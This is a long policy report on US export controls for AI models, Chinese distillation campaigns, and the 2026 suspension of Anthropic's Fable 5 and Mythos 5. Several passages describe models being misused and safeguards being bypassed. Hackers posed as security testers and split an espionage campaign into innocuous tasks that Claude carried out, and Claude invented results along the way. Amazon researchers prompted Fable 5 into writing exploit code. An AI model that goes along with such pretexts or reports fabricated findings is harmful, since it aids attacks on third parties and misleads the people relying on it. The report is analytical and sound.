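4E091 did not cover published weights, however many operations had gone into training them. It also did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the capability of the best published model. The threshold for closed models at any time was therefore 10^26 operations or the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was larger.

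In the rule's preamble, BIS justified the first exclusion by saying that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks from those models at the time. The best open models were then less capable than the best closed ones. BIS justified the second exclusion by saying that someone who wanted a model for an attack would have no reason to steal a closed one that was weaker than a model they could download.

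Three invented models show how the exclusions worked together. Suppose no earlier open model has raised the threshold above 10^26, and the developer of Model C first keeps the weights private and then publishes them.

| Model | Training operations | While C is private | After C is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Depends on how many operations it takes to match C |
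| B, closed | 6 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| C, open in the end | 3 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |

At first, A's developer needs a licence to send the model's weights to a bank in Warsaw, and BIS's default is to refuse it. The developer needs no licence to send them to a German company with a secure data centre in Frankfurt. B's developer can send its model's weights to either, subject to the EAR's other restrictions, such as those on military users.

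Publishing C removes the controls on C and may remove them from A as well. If it takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model as good as C, the threshold rises to that number and A falls below it. This is true even if A is the better model, because the test depends on how many operations were used to train A, not on how well it performs. But if C's developer wasted much of its computing power, and a more efficient laboratory could match C with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rises only to that number and A remains controlled.

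The developer of A would have to work out which of these was true. The rule measured capability by "widely used benchmarks", but the provisions on the moving threshold do not name any. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a developer could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide. Training methods improve, so matching a given open model takes fewer operations over time. A closed model could in principle drop out of the control and later come back under it without being changed.

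A company could also train C further and keep the result private. BIS did not control the resulting model if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or a tenth of the original training, whichever was greater. For C the limit would be 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly as many as the entire training of Llama 3.1 took.

### Whether to leave open weights out

The most obvious objection to the exemption is that a developer could remove a model from control by publishing its weights. A developer needed a licence to send the weights privately to one Polish bank, but not to post them for the whole world. If the weights were dangerous for one foreign company to have, it is hard to see why they would be safe for everyone to have. BIS knew about this gap, because its conditions for data centres end by stating that they do not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data,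 or code".

Commercial interest provided some protection against the release of model weights. A developer that sells access to its best model would lose most of that income by giving away the weights, which took months of computing to produce. This incentive is weaker for a company that makes its money elsewhere, as Meta did when it published Llama 3.1, or for one that trails the leaders and wants to undercut them. It offers no protection if a government pays a company to publish.

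The exemption also gave foreign developers influence over American controls. A Chinese company that published a strong enough model could raise the threshold for American closed ones. Because benchmarks average over many tasks, American weights could be released from control even if the Chinese model was much worse at, for instance, designing a pathogen. BIS might reply that controlling those weights would be useless by then, at least for purposes that the Chinese model served equally well.

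In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 into a chatbot for military use. Meta's terms forbid military use, but they did not stop the researchers. The case is limited evidence of how dangerous open weights are, since Llama 2 was an old and fairly weak model and there was no sign that the chatbot gave the army anything it lacked.

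A licence requirement for publication would also have affected Americans, because nobody can post a file on the open web for one country alone, as Zimmermann found with his "US only" tag in 1991. If BIS had refused permission to publish a model, American universities, hospitals and small companies would have lost it too. NTIA found in its 2024 report that open weights let people with fewer resources take part in AI research and let users work without sending their data to another company. It advised the government to watch the risks and be ready to act, but not to restrict publication yet.

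It was also unclear whether the rule was constitutional. The judges who ruled for Bernstein in 1999 objected to this kind of licence, but their opinion is no longer binding, and a court might well treat weights differently from source code. BIS avoided the question by exempting publication.

In January 2025 the exemption probably made little difference, since Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained with well below 10^26 operations and would not have been controlled anyway. BIS had weighed benefits against risks only as they stood then, so its reasoning left room to withdraw the exemption for later models if the balance shifted.

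### May 2025 and the end of 4E091

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would replace the rule and had told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

Lawyers disagreed about the announcement's legal effect. Ten days later the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent told its clients in *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that BIS had rescinded the rule. The announcement's web page said that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the attached PDF said that it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the matter. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the department had only begun the process. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally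 in effect, because an agency has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

BIS had tried to formalize the rescission that winter. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier still described the rescission as informal. 4E091 was therefore still on the control list in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, although BIS was not enforcing it.

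The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in the Federal Register, and said it had never enforced the rule. The new rule kept a few of the old provisions on chips but removed 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list no longer has an entry for model weights, so a developer that wants to send closed weights abroad needs a licence only if another part of the EAR requires one, such as the rules on embargoed countries and military users, or if BIS sends it an is-informed letter.

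## September 2025 to May 2026: company bans on Chinese users

BIS let people abroad use American models through a server, but the companies running the servers barred users in some countries. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia, and Google does not include mainland China in its list of places where Gemini models are available. Companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not use Anthropic's commercial services either, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The companies set these limits in their terms of service and enforce them by closing accounts. Their experience is the best evidence of how well a provider can keep out people it has barred.

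### The ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on certain regions to cover any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that Chinese firms were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services wherever its offices are, and that such companies could also use Anthropic's models for distillation.

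OpenAI had already closed ChatGPT to China, so only the ownership test in Anthropic's rule was new. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) nevertheless described the rule as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could all be affected. As written, the rule also covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish company with a factory in South Carolina, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of it.

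### What a provider can check

A provider can check several things to help determine who will use its model's answers, but none of them is conclusive.

| Check | What the provider learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | The country a connection appears to come from | Where the user is, and whom the user works for |
| Payment | Who pays the bill | Who types the prompts |
| Company ownership | Who holds the shares, if the records are public and current | Control through a minority stake, and the customer's own customers |
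| Identity document | That a real person stands behind the account | Who employs that person, and who else uses the account |

A provider can run the first two checks on everyone with little effort. Checking ownership takes research, because a chain of holding companies may run through several countries. Identity checks take users' time and require them to give up some privacy, so Anthropic uses them selectively. It began asking some Claude users for a passport or driving licence in April 2026, TechRadar reported.

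*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) measured how well a country ban worked in the early days of ChatGPT. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise words that the chatbot overused, such as "delve", and ran it on preprints, the papers that scientists post before peer review. By August 2023 about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries where OpenAI blocked it. Scientists who do not write English easily have more reason to use a chatbot, so the researchers also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and found that use was still higher in the blocked ones.

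They concluded that the ban had failed in science. But scientists could evade it easily, because polishing an abstract takes one or two prompts, which a co-author abroad could send. Training another model on the answers requires millions of them, and attacking a company requires the model to keep working for hours.

### The GTG-1002 attacks

Within about two weeks of announcing the ownership rule, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code, its tool that lets a model write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

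The operators picked the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and secrets that turned out to be public.

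Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At their peak, they came several times a second, faster than any person could type. That is good evidence that software was running the attacks, but the evidence about who was behind them is weaker. Anthropic did not explain why it attributed the group to the Chinese state or how the group had obtained accounts on a service closed to China, and outsiders cannot examine its logs.

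If the attribution is right, the country ban failed to keep out the kind of user it was most important to stop. Anthropic found the group through its behaviour, when the sustained attack set off the company's detection systems. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. Anthropic could not have done this if the group had been running a downloaded model. But some of the break-ins had already succeeded, and Anthropic cannot see whether the group carried on with another company's model.

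Several Chinese state-linked groups also used Google's Gemini in late 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). One of them, APT31, posed as a security researcher and had the model analyse the results of tests against American targets. Another used it several days a week for help with its code, though Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules. Google disabled the accounts it found and had not yet seen any group gain a breakthrough capability.

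### How distillation works

Hackers need the model while they work, so closing their accounts at least interrupts them. A company that distils a model keeps the answers after its accounts are closed. In the usual method:

1. The company writes prompts for the ability it wants, such as thousands of broken programs with a request to repair each one.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers along with any reasoning the provider displays.
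3. It discards bad answers. With code, it can run each repaired program to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token the teacher generated. The penalty is about 1.6 if that probability was 0.2, and about 0.1 if it was 0.9. Reducing the penalty therefore makes the student's output more like the teacher's.

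In the original technique, from 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. An API customer normally gets only the finished text, which is why *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes today's practice as a form of synthetic data.

A company can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

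Small experiments give some idea of how much a model can learn from other models' outputs. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its score on school arithmetic problems rose from under 1% to between 52 and 55%, but only to 3.4% when it was trained on questions and answers without the working. On harder mathematics, the worked solutions raised its score to between 12 and 16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone. Part of the gain in arithmetic probably came from learning how to set out an answer, since Meta's chat version of the same model can solve most of those problems.

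*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested longer tasks in which a student model could query a closed teacher model as it worked. Two small students, with four and nine billion weights, gained between 4 and 10 points on two outside coding benchmarks taken without the teacher's help. In the setting used for training, a student that learned from scores on its own attempts reached 59.8, compared with 55.4 for one that only imitated the teacher's replies.

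Lambert points out that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing power, and answers from another company's model cannot replace them. A lab that distils therefore still needs chips. It also needs skill, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's answers made the student worse.

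The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, conceded in an April 2026 memorandum that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic worries that the student model may gain a dangerous ability without the teacher model's safeguards. That seems likely if the company discards the teacher model's refusals along with other answers it can't use.

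### The campaigns American labs reported

After DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of training on answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI alleged in a memo to the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was still doing so. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, and The News added that OpenAI had linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees. According to congressional testimony by Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, OpenAI also reported in the memo activity by other Chinese developers and some university labs, and attacks from Russia.

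Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in other languages. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It reported that private companies and researchers worldwide had made such attempts, and did not blame China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February, gives the most detailed figures. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token estimates below use Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

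| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and use of tools |

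That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. Commercial resellers supplied much of the access. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

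Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their services. It has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for tighter export controls. But Chinese researchers have described the practice themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found a November 2024 paper in which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba.

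### How much the answers helped

*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) argued that distillation may explain why the best Chinese models stay about seven months behind the best American ones, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. The inference is weak, since companies that read the leaders' papers and buy similar chips a little later could also follow at a steady distance. Mahmood conceded that the effect of the campaigns is hard to estimate.

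The DeepSeek figures do not fit his explanation well. Lambert thinks 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a DeepSeek model, and guesses that a small team ran them without much of the company knowing. He takes the other two campaigns more seriously. Together they could have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, while Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build, used about 20 billion in the comparable stage of training. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models despite taking by far the fewest answers. But Anthropic could count only the use it had detected, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI.

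In June 2026 the newsletter Interconnected, whose author had visited most of China's leading labs, suggested why the suspects were DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. All three are independent companies without the user data that Alibaba or ByteDance can draw on. China has few firms that sell good training data, so the independents use answers from American models as a shortcut. By this account, cutting off those answers would set a few labs back until Chinese suppliers met the demand.

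American officials give distillation more weight. One told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The officials may have evidence they have not released. Judging by the public evidence, distillation has probably helped some Chinese labs noticeably with coding and tool use, but nobody can tell from that evidence how many months they gained.

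### What a leaky ban is worth

A ban that some users evade can still be useful if it makes access slower, more expensive or easier to detect. Even with a reseller's markup, API access would cost far less than chips. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, while 20,000 H100 chips cost several hundred million dollars. Lambert thinks a Chinese lab can get access to a banned API far more easily than it can smuggle in and set up tens of thousands of chips.

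Whether the bans delayed Chinese labs is harder to judge. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently had no trouble with access at that point. Labs without a reliable reseller may have given up or settled for training on the outputs of weaker models, but Anthropic's figures would not include them.

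The evidence for detection is better. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A provider that has barred a whole class of users can also close their accounts without proving they did harm. Anthropic did not say how quickly it cut MiniMax off, or how many of the 13 million exchanges came after it noticed the campaign.

Some people doubt that stopping distillation would hold Chinese labs back. *Interconnected* suggests that letting some of it continue might keep them behind, because a model trained on another model's answers cannot outperform it. Lambert disagrees, citing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which at one time was ahead of Opus, the larger model whose answers had helped to train it.

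To measure a ban's benefit, researchers would need to compare what a barred lab achieved with what it would have achieved without answers from the restricted model. They could train two copies of a large model, one on a stronger model's answers and the other on data that cost as much to make. Providers could publish how long barred accounts survive and how many exchanges each completes. The difference between resellers' prices and official ones would show how much the ban adds to the price of access. Nobody appears to have published such figures for the bans of 2025 and 2026. Sokhansanj proposed in July 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether open-weight models already provide the same help.

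Congress and the White House acted before a measurement was available. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 for a bill that would have the Commerce Department identify foreign companies that distil American models, and the networks that sell them accounts. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which cuts foreign organisations off from American goods and technology. In a memorandum the next day, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with the labs. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), IAPS, a think tank that favours tighter limits, called the bill and the memorandum useful first steps and asked the government to consider distillation when it licenses chip exports.

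### Who has to prove their identity

Anthropic responded to the campaigns by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said distillers had exploited most. Most of the users subject to these checks had done nothing wrong. They included students and small companies, who often depend on cheap or free access, and security researchers, who need a capable model to find flaws before attackers do.

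According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may ask for a live selfie. It refuses scans, student cards, temporary paper documents and licences stored on a phone. An American whose only licence has expired, or who is waiting for a replacement, can therefore fail the check. Businesses also have to supply an address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can look at them to decide an appeal but says it does not copy them or use them for training. TechRadar reported that some users still worried about where their documents would end up.

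A broader campaign against distillation could also affect Americans who train models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said AI companies generally do this to one another. University groups and small developers rely on the technique too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warned in May 2026 that talk of "distillation attacks" could make a standard research method look like a crime. Sokhansanj wants the government to pursue false identities and evasion of account bans, but not the use of a model's answers.

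The identity checks also did not reliably establish nationality, because Anthropic accepted driving licences, which most American states issue to foreign residents as well as citizens and which usually do not show nationality. A French engineer living in Seattle could pass with one. When the June order came a few weeks later, even a user whom Anthropic had verified might therefore be a foreign national under its terms.

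## June 2026: the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a framework for the reviews. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's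 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But agencies kept their existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them seven weeks before the framework was due.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic had introduced its first Mythos model in April. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to the public, so it offered access only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend important software. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

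On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics, including much of cybersecurity, an older, weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 answers many of these questions itself.

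Fable 5 depends heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. A classifier cannot tell whether someone who wants to find a flaw means to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore set the classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless. As a result, someone who tricked them slightly would usually get only a harmless answer. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one harmful ability, and a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them. Before Fable 5's release, American and British government testers and several private groups had spent thousands of hours testing it without finding a universal jailbreak.

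### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement had no end date and no exception for allied countries or Anthropic's own foreign employees.

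"Any destination" covers everyone abroad, including an American using the chatbot in a Paris hotel. "Foreign person" adds people inside the United States, such as foreign students and workers on visas. Anthropic and most newspapers wrote "foreign nationals", which is slightly too broad because it includes green-card holders.

Lutnick cited the power in section 4817 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The Commerce Department had never used that power before, according to an export control expert consulted for Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also cited the section of the EAR on military intelligence. Reuters reported that he cited the risk that the models would be diverted to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions.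 Both descriptions may be fair, since he named the danger that the regulation requires but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Lawyers soon disputed whether using a hosted model is an export.

### What set it off

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic has confirmed this, and that the order came after the government learned of the researchers' report. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

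Accounts of how the report reached the government rely on unnamed sources. The fullest, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon declined to comment.

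Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that this kind of assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He also said BIS had not consulted the other departments that normally review export licences, and did not have to.

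A second reported cause is a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Glasswing, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, the Korean company, of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had threatened export controls over the matter a couple of weeks before the letter. A person close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked, without any such threat.

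Some news reports named SK Telecom, which replied that there was no basis for linking it with China. Nobody has published evidence of a link. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted. It would also help explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is a weak reason to restrict Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and goes only to selected partners. Doubts about how Anthropic selected those partners would be a stronger reason.

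### What the two sides say happened

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had "reluctantly" imposed the control. Sacks wanted the control lifted once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Unnamed officials were harsher. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order, although the order's framework was voluntary and did not yet exist.

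A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. that Friday, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. But an official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Anthropic publicly called the bypass narrow and wrote that other available models could find the same flaws. It later published tests of rival models to support this.

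The two sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before sending the letter, and that Anthropic did not. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic had and whether it refused to fix the flaw. A person close to the company denies that it refused. Accounts from Anthropic's side also differ on what the government had agreed to before the launch. One person told Axios that officials had known the release date and not objected, but the company later said it had received explicit approval. No public document settles which account is correct.

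On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, put many of these points to Lutnick in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether officials showed the company the evidence, and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

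### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Answering a foreigner might break an export rule, and Anthropic could avoid that risk by turning everyone away. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available.

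When Amodei telephoned Lutnick that night and said that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, an arrangement that kept the models running for Americans might have complied with the letter without satisfying Lutnick, who signed it.

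### The narrower options

Blocking by location would have been the quickest option, because Anthropic already used location to keep out users in China and a few other places. It could have refused every connection from outside the United States within hours. Some people abroad would have got through with a virtual private network, which disguises where a connection comes from. The larger problem was foreign persons inside the country, whom the letter also barred Anthropic from serving. A Brazilian student in Boston, for example, connects from an American address, so a location block would not have stopped her.

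To identify the users the order barred, Anthropic would have needed to check each user's citizenship or immigration status. An American passport would have been sufficient proof. Other users would have had to supply something like a green card or proof of refugee status, because a driving licence was not enough. Anthropic could not have collected and examined millions of documents in one evening, and it would also have had to stop people from sharing accounts afterwards.

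Even a good check might not have protected Anthropic from large fines. If ten million foreign users had tried to get in and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have committed at least 10,000 violations. At $300,000 each, the maximum civil fine would in theory have been $3 billion.

Anthropic could instead have served only verified American businesses. A company's registration is easier to check than a person's nationality, and a company organised under US law is not a foreign person even if foreigners own it. But its staff may be foreign persons, so each business would have had to identify its foreign employees and contractors, keep them away from every tool that used the model, and assure Anthropic that it had done so. Anthropic also sold access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and would have needed their help to verify those customers.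 Only the government could remove the need to identify foreign employees, by exempting them, and it did so for a list of organisations two weeks later.

Anthropic could also have applied for individual licences, using the procedure in Lutnick's letter. But licences are suited to sales where officials can examine a known buyer and the intended use, such as a machine tool for one factory, and not to a chatbot that anyone can join. Anthropic could realistically have applied only for large customers. Several departments would have had to review those applications, so no licence could have arrived that evening, and BIS presumes refusal under the military-intelligence section.

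The last option was to disable only the capability that worried officials. Anthropic's classifiers could already redirect requests to Opus 4.8, but the request in Amazon's report looked like ordinary programming. To block it reliably within 90 minutes, Anthropic would probably have had to divert most coding work, which is a large part of what people pay for. A more precise filter took until the end of June. Filtering was unsuitable for Mythos 5, because its users wanted the capability that the filter would block. After the letter arrived, a filter alone would not have been enough, because the licence requirement applied to the models regardless of what they could still do.

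The government could also have limited the letter to China, Russia and the other countries named in the military-intelligence section. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls a worldwide requirement under that section unprecedented. But Anthropic already barred customers in China and Russia, so a letter limited to such countries would have changed little except the penalties. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could later publish a control that specifies which technical abilities it covers, so that every developer knows the limit. Such a control would take longer to write than a letter to one company.

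### Customers who used the models indirectly

Many businesses did not know exactly where they were using Fable 5. For example, if an insurer in Ohio had claims software that always sent documents to the latest Claude model, the insurer would have started using Fable 5 automatically, and so would any contractors in India who worked with the same software.

Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for such connections in test systems as well as live ones, and in services bought from other companies. Customers also had to check what their software would do when the model did not respond, since it might retry or switch to another model automatically. Any replacement Anthropic suggested would take work to adopt. Opus 4.8 was still running, but a business might have promised its own customers a particular model, or need to test a new one before relying on it. The law firm also recommended recording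 when access ended and which model took over.

Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so customers did not have to sort their employees by nationality that weekend. If Anthropic had reopened the models only to Americans, customers would have had to, and a small firm with one foreign programmer might well have found it easier to go without the models.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to the US official quoted by Axios, the company at first wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes insufficient and asked for more. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible.

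On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations on a list attached to a new letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported from the letter's text that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. That was far fewer than had used Mythos before, and it left out the foreign partners. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He did not relax the controls on Fable 5, even though it has stronger safeguards, possibly because officials could check every organisation that would get Mythos 5 by name but could not do the same for the users of a public chatbot.

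Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

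| Dates in 2026 | Licence required under Lutnick's letters | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | None | The public, outside the regions Anthropic bars | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | For everyone abroad and every foreign person | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | The same, except for Mythos 5 at listed organisations and at Anthropic | No customers | The listed American organisations, as Anthropic restored access |
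| From 1 July | None | The public, outside the regions Anthropic bars | The listed American organisations |

After 30 June, Anthropic could have restored access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad without a licence from Lutnick, but it chose to agree with the government first on which of them would get it.

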